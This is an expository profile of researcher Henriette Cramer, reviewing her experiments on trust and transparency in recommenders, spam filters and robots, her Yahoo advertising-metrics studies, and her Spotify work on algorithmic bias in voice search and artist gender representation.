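# Henriette Cramer: from trust in adaptive systems to algorithmic responsibility at Spotify

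## Career and research posts, from Amsterdam to PaperMoon AI

Henriette Cramer is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Since the 2000s she has worked on software that makes decisions on people's behalf. She began as a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, where she ran experiments on when and why people trust such software. She later led efforts at the music service Spotify to understand and reduce the harm that the company's algorithms might do. She now works in San Francisco on the quality and safety of artificial intelligence, through a company called PaperMoon AI.

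Cramer's early research was on adaptive and autonomous systems. An adaptive system changes its behaviour by learning from data or from its user. A trainable spam filter is adaptive because it changes which messages it blocks after its owner marks some as junk. An autonomous system, in Cramer's usage, takes some decisions that a person would otherwise take. The same filter is also autonomous when it removes a message without asking. Cramer's later work centred on recommender systems, which predict what a person will want and choose or rank items accordingly. A music service uses one to fill a playlist for a particular listener.

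### Amsterdam and Stockholm

Cramer did her doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam's Human-Computer Studies lab. In a profile on the website of Mediamatic, an Amsterdam arts organisation, she described its themes as user control versus system autonomy, transparency (how far a system shows its user why it did what it did) and trust. Her experiments used spam filters, an art recommender and social robots. The university awarded her doctorate on 23 April 2010. A 2026 biography of Cramer describes the same research as a PhD on trust in AI.

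She had already moved to Sweden by the time of the award. On 11 November 2009, Future Applications Lab's *Henriette Cramer joins as a Postdoc at FAL* (2009) announced her as a postdoctoral fellow of ERCIM, a European consortium of computer science institutes, at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science and the Mobile Life Centre in Stockholm. According to the notice, her doctoral work had found that features recommended in the research literature, such as explanations of results or sociable behaviour, could not be applied directly in every situation, and that people often behaved unexpectedly because of what they believed a system was doing.

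In Stockholm, Cramer moved from experiments to studying products that people had already chosen to use. The best documented of these studies concerns Foursquare, a phone app with which people told others where they were. Researchers had long studied location-sharing, but much of their work concerned systems that tracked users automatically. Foursquare's users instead "checked in" by hand at a named venue. Every user could see the venues, a check-in could reach a very large audience, and the service offered incentives for taking part. In *Performing a check-in*, Cramer, Rost and Holmquist (2011) examined the social habits that had developed among Foursquare's users. They interviewed 20 users in depth and collected 47 survey responses.

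Earlier work had focused on privacy and on the large volume of data that location-sharing might produce. The Foursquare users were more concerned with performance. They checked in before an audience and thought about what they were showing. Norms had begun to form about when to check in, and some of them conflicted. Twenty interviews can identify such norms but cannot establish how many of Foursquare's users held them, and the 47 survey responses add little evidence on that.

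Cramer's group also built apps for the service. In May 2010, Future Applications Lab (2010) reported, intern Sebastian Büttner released an Android app that let people check in by scanning a barcode sticker at a venue. A few days later the group released Spotisquare, a web app that attached Spotify playlists to Foursquare venues, so that visitors to a café could hear the music others had chosen for it and add their own songs. Cramer joined Spotify some years later.

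Cramer continued to work on robots, contributing to LIREC, a project on robots as companions, with Mattias Jacobsson, Ylva Fernaeus, Lars Erik Holmquist and Sara Ljungblad. The Stockholm team studied robots in everyday surroundings for the project. The bibliography page *Henriette Cramer* also lists a 2012 paper, with Ljungblad as first author, on a robot at work in a hospital. The question in its title is whether the machine was "something alien or an intelligent colleague". Themes from the doctorate are easy to recognise in this work, which had moved out of the laboratory.

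### Running studies through app stores

By 2010 researchers could use an app store to distribute a prototype to thousands of people, compared with the few dozen they could reach through interviews. Cramer helped organise a series of workshops, called "Research in the large", on how to do research this way. The first took place in Copenhagen in September 2010 at UbiComp, a conference on computing built into everyday surroundings. Her fellow organisers were Mattias Rost and Nicolas Belloni from the Stockholm lab, Frank Bentley of Motorola and Didier Chincholle of Ericsson. In their call for papers, they asked how researchers would have to adapt their evaluation methods and how they should handle validity and ethics at such a scale.

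Studying people through an app store poses practical difficulties. Anyone can download the app, for any reason, and researchers mostly see a log of taps, whereas in a laboratory they pick the participants, set them a task and can ask what they were thinking. *Meet your Users in Situ*, a later chapter on collecting data from inside apps, lists the challenges that Cramer, Rost, Belloni and Bentley had identified in 2010, starting with getting the data researchers want from the group they want to study.

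Cramer organised a second workshop in 2011 with Rost, Bentley and David Ayman Shamma. The third took place in San Francisco in September 2012 at MobileHCI, a conference on mobile devices. *Research in the large 3.0* (Poppinga, Cramer and colleagues, 2012) describes its subject as app stores, wide distribution and big data. A year later Rost, Morrison and colleagues (2013), including Cramer and Bentley, wrote in *Informing future design via large-scale research methods and big data* that app stores had proved a successful way to gather large amounts of data and draw lessons for design from it, but that researchers had yet to explore the method's full potential.

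Scale also raised a question of consent, and Cramer helped to organise a separate workshop on it in Vancouver in May 2011, with Rost, Wendy Mackay, Adam Greenfield, and Donald McMillan, Alistair Morrison and Matthew Chalmers of the University of Glasgow. In their announcement on the Future Applications Lab blog, the organisers wrote that nobody can ask a million users to sign a consent form, that people will probably skip a notice inside an app, and that those who do read it may not understand it. They asked whether everyone who downloads an app is a participant, whether researchers who log people's actions take on added responsibilities, and whether they can ever be sure that no harm will come to people who do not know they are in a study. The organisers did not want to give up the research, because they thought that would waste a huge opportunity. Much the same questions apply to companies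 that record what their customers do and adjust their products accordingly, as Cramer's next two employers did.

### Yahoo: what an advertisement costs the page around it

By 2015 Cramer was working for Yahoo in Sunnyvale, California. According to the 2026 biography, her work there included "at-scale instrumentation and metrics", meaning the code that records what users do in a product and the numbers a company computes from those records. Her publications from this period are mostly about advertising, and they repeatedly address the difference between what a company can easily count and what its users experience.

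One of them deals with native advertising, in which a paid item copies the form and style of the content around it. In a news app, for instance, a native ad looks much like an article summary. In *Effects of Ad Quality & Content-Relevance on Perceived Content Quality*, Cramer (2015) found that even high-quality native ads could lower people's opinion of the site if they were too close in subject to its content. This is awkward for anyone who builds software to match ads to pages, because such software normally aims for relevance. Later work by Cramer and former Yahoo colleagues cites the paper to support the point that readers need to be able to tell ads from articles if they are to keep thinking well of the news.

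*Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* examines the monetary cost of such damage. The Mozilla Foundation's author pages, *Henriette Cramer* and *Jofish Kaye*, credit the study to both of them; the two had already organised a workshop on playful mobile experiences together in 2010. The study used data on ten million people from three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, in which the ordinary running of the site had exposed some people to intrusive ads and not others.

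After people saw the intrusive ads, their traffic, searches and clicks on Yahoo fell by as much as 6 per cent, and the reduction lasted for more than sixty days. Because logs don't record whether people found an ad unpleasant, the researchers also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the ads, and confirmed that they differed in intrusiveness. They then compared the lost revenue with what advertisers had paid, and concluded that front-page prices did not suitably reflect the loss. The 6 per cent is the largest effect they saw, and the typical effect may have been smaller. Anyone who looked only at an ad's own earnings, or stopped counting after a day, would miss a loss of this kind.

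The opposite mistake is to read satisfaction into behaviour that has another cause. Advertisers commonly judge the page that opens after a click by dwell time, which is how long people stay, and bounce rate, the share who leave almost at once. Goyal, Bron and colleagues point out that a person may stay a long time out of confusion, in *Designing for Mobile Experience Beyond the Native Ad Click*, which reports work that Cramer and three others did while at Yahoo Labs. To test what the usual measures miss, the researchers began with 1,200 landing pages from Yahoo's news app that counted as successes because they had a bounce rate of 20 per cent or less and an above-average dwell time. They chose twelve of these, four each on cars, health and education. The four pages on each subject were an article-like "advertorial" with video, an advertorial without video, an open advertisement with video,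 and an open advertisement without.

Paid online workers then viewed the pages in a browser-based imitation of the app and rated them on usability, novelty, enjoyment and whether they were worth the time. The ratings varied considerably, even though all the pages fell into the same favourable class based on the logs. Video improved some aspects of the experience, and the advertorial style had mixed effects. Goyal and colleagues concluded that asking people about their experience provides information that dwell time and bounce rate do not.

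The study used real ads, with only one of each type per subject, so a difference between a video page and a static one might come from something else about those two ads. The researchers accepted this weakness for the sake of realism. They had another 480 workers rate the pages' appearance to check whether some simply looked better than others. The ratings were similar, except for layout.

Averages can also hide divided opinion. Katie O'Donnell of Indiana University and Cramer surveyed 296 people in the San Francisco Bay Area about ads that adapt to the individual, and presented the results in Florence in May 2015 in *People's Perceptions of Personalized Ads*. Respondents rated the statement that they did not care whether advertisers collected data about the websites they visited. The average was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is close to neutral, but half of them disagreed and 24 per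 cent agreed. A company that designed for the average respondent would therefore be designing for a minority. The survey also found that 54 per cent liked receiving personalised ads and 20 per cent did not.

O'Donnell and Cramer followed the survey with interviews of 60 to 100 minutes with 13 teenagers and 11 adults, who brought their own phones and laptops and reacted to whatever ads appeared on live sites and apps. Many of them counted an ad as personalised only if they could think of a reason for it, such as a recent search, and attributed the rest to coincidence. They were annoyed when ads for a product kept coming after they had bought it. One man who had bought a jacket wished the system would now show him a shirt to go with it. Cramer's doctoral work had also dealt with how people work out for themselves what an adaptive system is doing, and O'Donnell and Cramer note in passing that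 explaining such systems is "notoriously difficult". The survey sample was better educated than the general population, and the interviews were not meant to be representative, so the percentages describe a group of Bay Area residents and should not be generalised much further.

### Spotify and PaperMoon AI

Cramer first worked on voice at Spotify in San Francisco, leading research on how people talk to a music service, including vague requests such as "play me something" that leave most of the choice to the software. She then turned to algorithmic bias, the systematic and unfair favouring of some people or groups by a computer system. In the abstract for a Heidelberg lecture, *Assessing algorithmic impact in practice*, she observed that people in industry had few standard processes for dealing with such bias, and offered examples from music. She became a director, led the company's responsible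 AI strategy and set up data teams.

By early 2023, Cramer was Director of Algorithmic Impact in Spotify's Trust & Safety team. She is given that title in *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations*, an interview on Spotify's news site with her and Amar Ashar, the Head of Algorithmic Policy. She explained that personalised playlists and search give musicians and podcast makers a chance to find an audience, so the company had a duty to reduce unintended harm and to represent a wide range of creators from around the world. In the trust experiments, and in most of the advertising research, the person affected by the system was the one using it. A recommender also affects the musicians it passes over, who may never use the software and whose loss would not show up in a survey of listeners.

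In the interview, Ashar said it was an oversimplification to speak of a single "Spotify Algorithm", because many algorithms and human editors together determine what a listener is offered. Responsibility for the outcome is also shared. Cramer described working closely with product, policy, legal and research teams, and using algorithmic assessments to catch problems before they happened. Her example was the AI DJ, a newly released feature that plays a personal selection of music with spoken commentary and that brought her back to voice technology. Spotify had tested it in a closed setting before releasing it as a beta, and planned to keep studying it. Because Spotify published the interview about itself, it is good evidence of titles, aims and procedures but weak evidence of results. The studies of bias in music recommendation that Cramer and her colleagues published are a better guide to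 results.

Cramer's experience in Stockholm and at Yahoo was directly useful here. To find out whether a recommender treats groups of artists unevenly, a company has to record what happens across a very large service, choose a metric to summarise it, and understand what that metric leaves out. She had already worked on each of these problems with apps and advertisements.

She has since left Spotify. The most recent account of her work is the notice for *Safe(r) AI*, an online seminar on 25 February 2026 from Digital Futures, a research centre at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The notice describes her as the founder of PaperMoon AI and a researcher and practitioner in AI quality and safety, with more than 60 research publications and several patents. It mentions no co-founder and describes no products or clients, so it remains unclear whether she has a co-founder and what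 exactly the company sells. Her seminar topic was why widely accepted principles for safer AI are still hard to put into practice.

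## Experiments on trust, transparency and control

Cramer's doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), examines how people respond to software that learns and makes decisions. The more such a system does by itself, the harder it is to understand and predict, but people benefit from it only if they trust it enough to hand over some control. Cramer ran six studies on this conflict between autonomy and control, and on social behaviour by machines, such as politeness, sympathy or touch, which designers hoped would make complicated systems feel more natural to deal with.

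Vanessa Evers and Bob Wielinga co-authored the papers on all six studies, and Maarten van Someren worked on the two about art recommendations and spam filters. The three also wrote a chapter with Cramer, *Interacting with Adaptive Systems* (Evers, Cramer and colleagues, 2010), which discusses three studies of adaptive and autonomous agents alongside the earlier literature.

### Explaining an art recommender

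The main example is an experiment with software that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Several earlier researchers had suggested that people would trust and accept a recommender more if it showed its reasons. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in *The effects of transparency on trust*. Their co-authors included Satyan Ramlal, Lloyd Rutledge, Natalia Stash and Lora Aroyo. The paper won its journal's prize for the best article of the year (Kobsa, 2009, *Winner of 2008 UMUAI Best Paper Award*).

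The recommender, CHIP, used labels that museum experts had given each work, such as artist, place, period, theme and technique. A user rated works from one to three stars, and CHIP looked for others that shared properties with the ones the user liked. Researchers call this content-based recommendation. The common alternative, collaborative filtering, suggests what people with similar tastes have enjoyed.

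Each participant used one of three versions of the system. The plain version did not explain its recommendations. In the "why" version, a link under each recommendation opened a list of properties the artwork shared with works the participant had rated highly. The "sure" version instead showed the system's confidence, as a percentage, that the participant would be interested in the work. Participants had to pick six artworks for a short presentation about their own taste, thinking aloud while a researcher watched. They then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

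Cramer's group defined trust as a willingness to depend on the system even though it might make mistakes, and divided it into trust in the system's intentions and trust in its competence. They measured trust separately from its likely causes and effects. The questionnaire had separate seven-point scales for whether people felt they understood the recommendations, how competent they thought the system was, how far they trusted it and whether they meant to use it again. The researchers measured acceptance of the recommendations through behaviour, by counting how many of the six chosen works had come from the system.

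To measure acceptance of the system as a whole, they asked participants to imagine getting a free print of one work from a part of the collection they had not seen. Participants could either spend two minutes going through a catalogue with one work per page, or have the system propose three works and choose among those.

The analysis covered 60 people. The table compares the plain and "why" versions using the Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A low p value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The p values are one-tailed because the researchers had predicted that explanations would help.

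| Measure | Plain (22 people) | "Why" (19 people) | U | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (mean) | 4.4 | 4.9 | 136.5 | .025 |
| Perceived competence (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 190.0 | .310 |
| Trust (median) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 180.0 | .224 |
| Intent to use again (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 194.5 | .352 |
| Recommended works among the six chosen (median) | 1 | 2 | 125.5 | .013 |
| People who would let the system choose | 11 | 10 | – | not significant |

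People who saw explanations felt they understood the system better and accepted more of its suggestions. Their trust in it, their rating of its competence and their willingness to leave the choice to it were not significantly higher. But the medians for all three were half a point higher in the "why" group, and with about twenty people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

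The positive result on recommendations has a weakness too. The researchers left 22 of the 82 participants out of the analysis. Some had received no recommendations or had not noticed them, and some in the "why" group had never opened an explanation. The remaining "why" group therefore contained only people curious enough to click the link, who may have been more interested in the recommendations anyway.

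The confidence percentages had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants rated their usefulness at 3.7 out of 7, slightly below neutral. One participant liked a work that the system was 8 per cent sure about and disliked another at 27 per cent. The percentages stayed below 50 for most of a typical session because CHIP was still learning, and one participant took this to mean that it had no idea what they liked. Others began rating works just to raise the percentage. Several participants did not know what the percentages measured, so they could not use them to judge how far to rely on a recommendation.

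### Understanding, trusting and accepting

Among all 60 participants, those who felt they understood CHIP also tended to trust it, and those who trusted it were more likely to choose it over the catalogue. The rank correlation between trust and that choice was .45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding explanations raised understanding but did not clearly raise trust. People who like a system may be inclined to say both that they understand it and that they trust it, which would produce a correlation between understanding and trust without one causing the other.

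The number of recommendations people accepted did not correlate significantly with their willingness to let the system choose a print for them. Across the three versions, 32 participants would have let the system choose and 28 preferred to choose manually. In the interviews, the decision seemed to depend mostly on whether people thought they could find something they liked in the catalogue in the time allowed. Some said they trusted the system but still wanted to choose for themselves. This is reasonable when people enjoy browsing, and it means that measuring trust cannot replace measuring use.

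The researchers compared how 21 participants in the plain and "why" groups described the way CHIP worked with how it actually worked. Those who had seen explanations gave significantly more accurate descriptions (p = .0065). But how well participants thought they understood the system had practically no correlation (.005) with how well they actually understood it. The sample is small, but a correlation so close to zero is a good reason not to rely on asking people whether an explanation was clear.

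Explanations also exposed CHIP's limitations. When participants described why they liked a work, they often mentioned its colours, a sense of movement or a family story, none of which were among the museum's labels. Some people did not know what a "militia painting" was or why it should interest them, while an expert found the same label too simple. Seeing the explanations could therefore make a person think less of the system, and the researchers suggested this might have cancelled out any gain in trust.

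A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), tested whether people judged the system accurately by comparing participants' opinions of CHIP with its actual performance. The measures included recall, the share of a person's interests that the system had picked up. Opinion and performance were related only when participants were given explanations. This is a stronger argument for explanation than a higher trust score would have been, since trusting a recommender that has misread someone's taste doesn't help that person. Average trust can also stay the same while some people trust the system more and others less, each with good reason.

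Some participants who saw that a high rating for Asian art would bring them more of it began to underrate Asian works because they wanted variety. Cramer and colleagues warned that designers who show people a system's criteria should also let them correct those criteria directly. In the existing version, a single low rating could remove every work with the same theme from the recommendations, and some participants became wary of correcting CHIP at all.

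Participants used CHIP for only one session. Eight weeks later, 53 of the 60 answered a follow-up questionnaire and their opinions had hardly changed, but that does not show how people would feel after using CHIP for eight weeks. The stakes were also very low, because anyone could see immediately whether they liked a picture, and a bad recommendation had no consequences for them.

### Spam filters at work

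Mistakes by a spam filter can do much more harm, and the user may never notice them. In *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters*, Cramer, Evers and colleagues studied 43 people at two research organisations, using their own email at their own desks. The researchers asked participants not to check their email before the visit that day, so that they could be observed reading messages and dealing with junk as usual. Some participants had a trainable filter in the Thunderbird email program, others had a filter on the mail server that followed fixed rules, and some had both.

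Participants thought highly of their spam filters but did not rely on them much. On scales from 0 to 6, Cramer's thesis reports average ratings of 5.3 for usefulness and 3.2 for dependability, barely above the midpoint. A filter that catches most junk is useful because it saves time, even if it makes occasional mistakes. The dependability questions were more demanding, and included whether people trusted the filter not to label important messages as spam and whether they needed to check what it did. Losing one important message can matter more than saving a lot of time. Participants who received email from new clients said they could not risk a mistake, and some remembered a friend's message ending up as spam.

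Most people kept the chance to check suspected spam themselves. Fifteen let the filter only label the messages and 22 let it move them elsewhere, but only four let it delete them. Those who allowed the filter to do more also found it more useful and easier to use, but did not report significantly more trust in it. This pattern is tentative because only four people allowed deletion, but it is consistent with the art experiment's finding that people do not decide how much to delegate based on trust alone.

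People who had trained or corrected their filters trusted the training process more than those who had not, with a median of 5 against 3.5. In interviews they said they had seen the filter improve. Yet they were no more willing to let it move or delete messages. The comparison does not show whether training gave them confidence in the process or whether people who already had confidence were more likely to train.

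Many participants did not know what their filter was doing. Among those with an active Thunderbird filter, 29 per cent were unaware of it, despite its icons, junk button and warning messages. Everyone with the server filter knew about it, because it added a conspicuous note to the subject line of suspected spam. Some participants feared that invisible filters were deleting messages before they could see them.

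Misunderstandings affected how people trained the filter. Some mistook the junk button for a delete button and used it on legitimate messages they had finished with, which taught the filter that such messages were spam. One participant had missed the learning function and was writing rules by hand for "Viagra", "V-I-A-G-R-A" and so on, wondering why the program was so awkward. Others deliberately left some spam unmarked because it looked too much like ordinary mail and they did not want to confuse the filter, though these borderline messages would have been the most useful training examples. Cramer and colleagues recommended that designers make a filter's activity visible and encourage people to train it on borderline messages.

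Most participants were used to computers, and 28 of the 43 worked in areas related to computer science. People with less technical experience would probably not have understood their filters better.

### Filmed scenarios and a live emergency

In three of the other four studies, participants watched a film of somebody else using a machine and then answered questions about it. Using film allowed the researchers to show behaviour that available robots could not yet perform well, and to change one detail while keeping the rest the same. However, viewers had nothing at stake, and when they said they would follow a machine's advice, they were predicting their own behaviour.

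In the first experiment, reported in *Effects of autonomy, traffic conditions and driver personality traits on attitudes and trust*, Cramer, Evers, Nicander Kemper and colleagues (2008) showed 100 people films in which an in-car assistant gave either information or instructions, in light or heavy traffic. Viewers were most positive about the assistant when it gave instructions in light traffic. People who scored high on locus of control, a measure of how far they feel in charge of what happens to them, said they would be more likely to follow the instructions. This suggests that people who value being in control will not necessarily resist instructions from a machine, though the participants only watched films.

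Kemper and Alia Amin, of the Dutch research institute CWI, worked on a study of touch. Online, 119 people (84 per cent men, average age 25) watched a one-minute film of a woman whose computer program had failed. A small humanoid robot, sold partly as a toy, helped her recover her work. In some versions the robot offered help unasked, and in others it waited for her to ask. Some versions also showed the two exchanging taps, a hug and a high-five.

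Cramer, Kemper and colleagues (2009), in *'Give me a hug'*, found that the effect of touch on how dependable a robot seemed depended on who took the initiative. When the robot waited to be asked for help, viewers rated its dependability at 4.6 out of 7 if it touched the woman and 5.4 if it did not. When it offered help unasked, the ratings were 4.9 with touch and 4.8 without, which did not differ significantly. The researchers wrote in their discussion that touch made the proactive robot seem more dependable, but their figures do not support that. Touch had no significant effect on whether viewers would follow the robot's advice. Watching a hug is a poor test of how people respond to receiving one, and the researchers called for studies in which people experienced the contact themselves.

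For *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues (2010) showed 133 people films of a robot responding to the feelings of a person in a happy or an unhappy situation. The robot's response was accurate, neutral or wrong. Viewers trusted it less when it misread the person's feelings. Yet in the unhappy situation, they credited it with more empathy when it reacted as if things were going well. This may be partly because one of the four items on empathy asked whether the robot had tried to keep the person from worrying, and a viewer could easily take misplaced cheerfulness for an attempt at comfort.

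This interest in sympathetic robots had a practical origin. *The evaluation of empathy, autonomy and touch to inform the design of an environmental monitoring robot* describes plans for robots that would collect complaints and descriptions of smells from people in industrial areas, and might have to instruct them in an emergency. Cramer also worked on mobile agents for such situations with Andi Winterboer, Gregor Pavlin and Frans Groen, who wrote *Do you smell rotten eggs* with her and Evers (Winterboer, Cramer and colleagues, 2009). Designers hoped that people would answer more requests if the system was considerate in return.

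*Trying too hard* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, including Tim van Slooten and Mattijs Ghijsen, 2010), the last of the six studies, tested this hope in a live experiment. Participants searched a building for chemical containers while messages on a mobile device interrupted them. It was a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a person secretly operates a system that participants believe is automatic. Some messages were requests for information, such as the smell of a brown bag or the reading on a machine, and others were warnings to stay out of a room or leave the building.

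Half of the conditions used plain wording and the other half added sympathy. The plain warning about one room told people not to enter because the air quality was unacceptable. The sympathetic one began, "You appear worried about finishing, but please do not enter room 5". Sympathy did not make people answer more requests. It reduced their trust in the information and, more seriously, made them less likely to obey the warnings. It also made the experience less pleasant for people who scored low on empathy.

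The sympathetic messages in the filmed robot study may have failed because they used scripted wording to tell participants what they were feeling. Someone who was not worried about finishing would have known at once that the message was wrong. The extra words may also have made a warning seem less urgent. The experiment did not separate these explanations, so it gives no reason to expect well-timed and accurate sympathy to fail in the same way.

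When Cramer asked participants what they felt the system cared about most, 33 of the 50 people counted in the thesis chose "Keeping me safe". Five chose the machines, four the building, none the containers, and eight gave another answer. The conference paper has 44 participants, so its figures do not match these exactly. The thesis also combines both styles of message in this count, so the 33 answers cannot show whether sympathy made the system seem more caring. A system that keeps warning people about dangerous chemicals might seem caring however the warnings are worded.

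## Finding bias in a music service and choosing how to measure it

When Cramer began working on algorithmic bias at Spotify, companies were hearing many calls to address it but getting little advice on how. *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer, 2018) described the difficulty from inside a company. Research on bias was scattered across several communities and hard for a product team to apply. Cramer wrote the paper with Jean Garcia-Gathright, a colleague at Spotify, and Aaron Springer of the University of California, Santa Cruz. The three proposed an early procedure for addressing bias, based partly on conversations with teams that used machine learning in their products.

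The word "bias" caused some confusion because people use it in different senses. Some people who work on machine learning use it for any skew in a system, whether or not anyone intended it. In that sense every dataset is biased, because none represents the whole world. Others use it only for systematic and unfair discrimination, a meaning that Garcia-Gathright and her co-authors took from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum. In the slides for their paper, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues contrasted a playlist of new releases, which is intentionally skewed against old songs, with a system that gives certain genres too little room, which people could reasonably call unfair. A team therefore has to decide which skews it wants before it looks for those it should remove.

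### A checklist for product teams

The procedure was a checklist for finding bias in the input data, in the decisions made by the algorithm and the team, and in the outcomes. Each row described one kind of bias, and the team wrote down how it might affect the project, how urgent it was and what might reduce it.

If a team planned to build voice search from records of typed searches, the checklist would prompt it to ask whether people search differently when they speak. Spoken requests tend to be longer and more conversational, so some would probably fail. The team could collect spoken examples to address this. How urgent the problem is depends on whose requests fail and how often.

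A team that works through every row will find more problems than it can fix. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues suggested weighing how harmful each bias is, how widespread it is and what the business's priorities are. They also warned that biases can reinforce one another. An algorithm trained on skewed data produces skewed results, people respond to those results, and their responses become new training data. This loop makes it hard to tell where to intervene.

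Cramer presented the checklist to a wider audience in 2019, at a 90-minute tutorial for practitioners that she organised with Garcia-Gathright and Sravana Reddy of Spotify, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, and Hanna Wallach, Jenn Wortman Vaughan, Hal Daumé III and Miroslav Dudík of Microsoft Research. *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice*, the slides by Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, includes the checklist's questions. Under data, teams had to ask who would not take part in the product at all, and whether automated accounts had inflated some items. Under algorithm and team, they asked whether anyone in the group knew enough to recognise an "obvious" problem. Under outcomes, they named which listeners the product would work badly for.

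By then Cramer had concluded that a list might teach people about bias and still be impractical for everyday use. General questions did not help a team decide which problems mattered most in music, and a team that found a problem could not always fix it, because another team might own the data or the model. She recommended simplifying the list and adding methods for particular products.

In the tutorial, Holstein presented evidence that other companies had similar needs. He and his Microsoft colleagues had interviewed 29 practitioners in 25 product teams at ten large technology companies, and had run a survey with 267 respondents. Academic researchers usually took a dataset as given and tried to make the model fairer, whereas practitioners more often started with the data. Of the respondents who had tried to address a fairness problem, 73 per cent had focused on collecting more data. One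 interviewee said that without help in identifying which groups to check, a team finds out about a problem when "someone raises hell", and 62 per cent of respondents said such help would be very or extremely useful.

A team that knows what to fix still needs time to do it. Engineering teams work to a roadmap, a schedule of features they have promised to deliver, and work on bias competes with everything else on it. Managers may also consider a large change to a feature already in use too risky. Many teams first release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, and improve it later. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues thought that work on bias could proceed in the same way, starting with a narrow use or an imperfect measurement, but they saw a danger that the company would stop at the first version.

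They also described a form of technical debt, the extra work that early shortcuts create later. A young company builds with whatever data it has, which may come from only a few countries, and must rework its systems when it expands. They recommended hiring more diverse staff and training engineers to design for a global audience from the start.

### Songs that a voice search cannot find

Cramer and Springer followed one bias in Spotify's experimental voice search from discovery to correction. When a listener asks for "You Da Baddest", a track by the rapper Future, the speech recogniser changes "da" to standard English and writes "You're the baddest". The search engine then uses that title and may not find the track, which the listener could have found by typing its name.

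For *Play PRBLMS* (2018), Springer and Cramer first had one researcher ask for each of the 200 most popular tracks in the United States. About 7 per cent were hard to find. Nobody could repeat this by hand for millions of tracks, and one person's accent does not represent everybody's, so Springer and Cramer then used the service's own records.

Springer and Cramer divided each track's total number of streams by the number of times people had found it by voice, then took the logarithm. They called this measure "voice findability", although a high score means that a track is hard to find. For two tracks with a million streams each, one found by voice 10,000 times and the other 100 times, the ratios are 100 and 10,000. They flagged every track that scored more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. They chose this low threshold for an anomaly because a false alarm would only mean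 making a few extra recordings, while a missed track would stay hidden.

They applied the measure to the 5,000 tracks streamed most over 28 days in the summer of 2017, and compared the genres of the flagged tracks with English titles to the genres of the whole set.

| Genre | Share of the top 5,000 | Share of flagged tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 36% | 58% |
| Pop | 32% | 18% |
| Rock (classic and modern) | 12% | 2% |
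| Country | 9% | 12% |

Hip-hop and country artists often write titles in dialect, which would explain why both genres are over-represented. Springer and Cramer sorted the difficult titles into twelve categories, including dialect, newly coined words, numbers ("Twenty 8"), sounds that are not words ("OOOUUU"), symbols in place of letters (A$AP Ferg), censored swear words and puns. The recogniser came from an outside supplier, so they could not retrain it. They could add a limited number of words to its vocabulary, but this would have solved the problem for only five of the twelve categories.

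Springer and Cramer corrected the search instead, by giving tracks aliases. If the speech recogniser transcribes "Sk8er Boi" as "skater boy", the alias "skater boy" lets the search engine find the song. To learn how different people pronounced each name, they paid online workers 50 cents a task to record requests, and collected at least 15 recordings of each type of request per track. They ran the recordings through the same recogniser and chose the most common transcription as the alias.

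Springer and Cramer tried this on flagged tracks from the American top 1,000. They excluded titles in other languages and titles with ethnic slurs, which they did not want to pay people to say, leaving 50 tracks. Ten of these were false alarms, because more than a third of the recorded requests found the right track. They gave aliases to 20 of the other 40, chosen at random, and left the rest unchanged. People using their voice found the tracks with aliases significantly more often in the week after the change than in the week before (p < .001). The increase for the unchanged tracks was not significant (p = .093), though two of them became findable anyway, perhaps because the supplier had updated the recogniser.

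Random assignment makes this good evidence that the aliases worked, but the experiment covered one week and 20 popular tracks with English titles. The method would be harder to apply to obscure songs, which get too few voice requests for the ratio to be reliable.

A low number of voice requests for hip-hop could mean that the recogniser fails on hip-hop titles or that people who like hip-hop use voice less. Usage records cannot distinguish between these explanations, which usually makes bias hard to measure. The recordings resolved this problem because workers read out known titles and the researchers could check whether the search returned the right tracks. Forty of the 50 flagged tracks failed this check, so most of them did have a real fault.

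Few other biases in a recommender can be tested like this, because there is no correct song to play next and no correct share of women in a playlist to look up. Even in voice search, a failure may sometimes be welcome. Springer and Cramer point out that some artists in the electronic genre "witch house" may choose names such as GL▲SS †33†H to be obscure.

### Women artists in recommended and self-chosen listening

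Without a right answer, researchers need something to compare a recommender's results with. In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (2020), Avriel Epps-Darling of Harvard University, Romain Takeo Bouyer of Spotify and Cramer compared the music Spotify recommended with the music people chose for themselves. They used 30 days of streams, starting in April 2020, and counted a track as streamed if someone played it for at least 30 seconds. A stream was "programmed" if it came from a playlist made by an algorithm or an editor, and "organic" if the listener had searched for the track or played it from a personal library. Commercial data gave the artist's gender for about 86 per cent of streams.

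Women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 21.75 per cent of organic streams, which listeners chose themselves, and 23.55 per cent of programmed streams, which Spotify recommended. Recommended listening was therefore slightly more balanced, though both were far from equal. The difference does not show that the recommendations were fair, because people's own choices also depend on the music that radio stations, record companies and earlier recommendations have exposed them to. The researchers also counted only plays of 30 seconds or more, so the figures do not show how often Spotify recommended a woman's track that the listener skipped before then.

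Genre made a much larger difference. In rap and hip-hop, 95 per cent of streams went to male-only performers. In pop, about 40 per cent went to women or groups with at least one woman. All-female acts received around 0.7 per cent of metal streams, and mixed groups 7 per cent.

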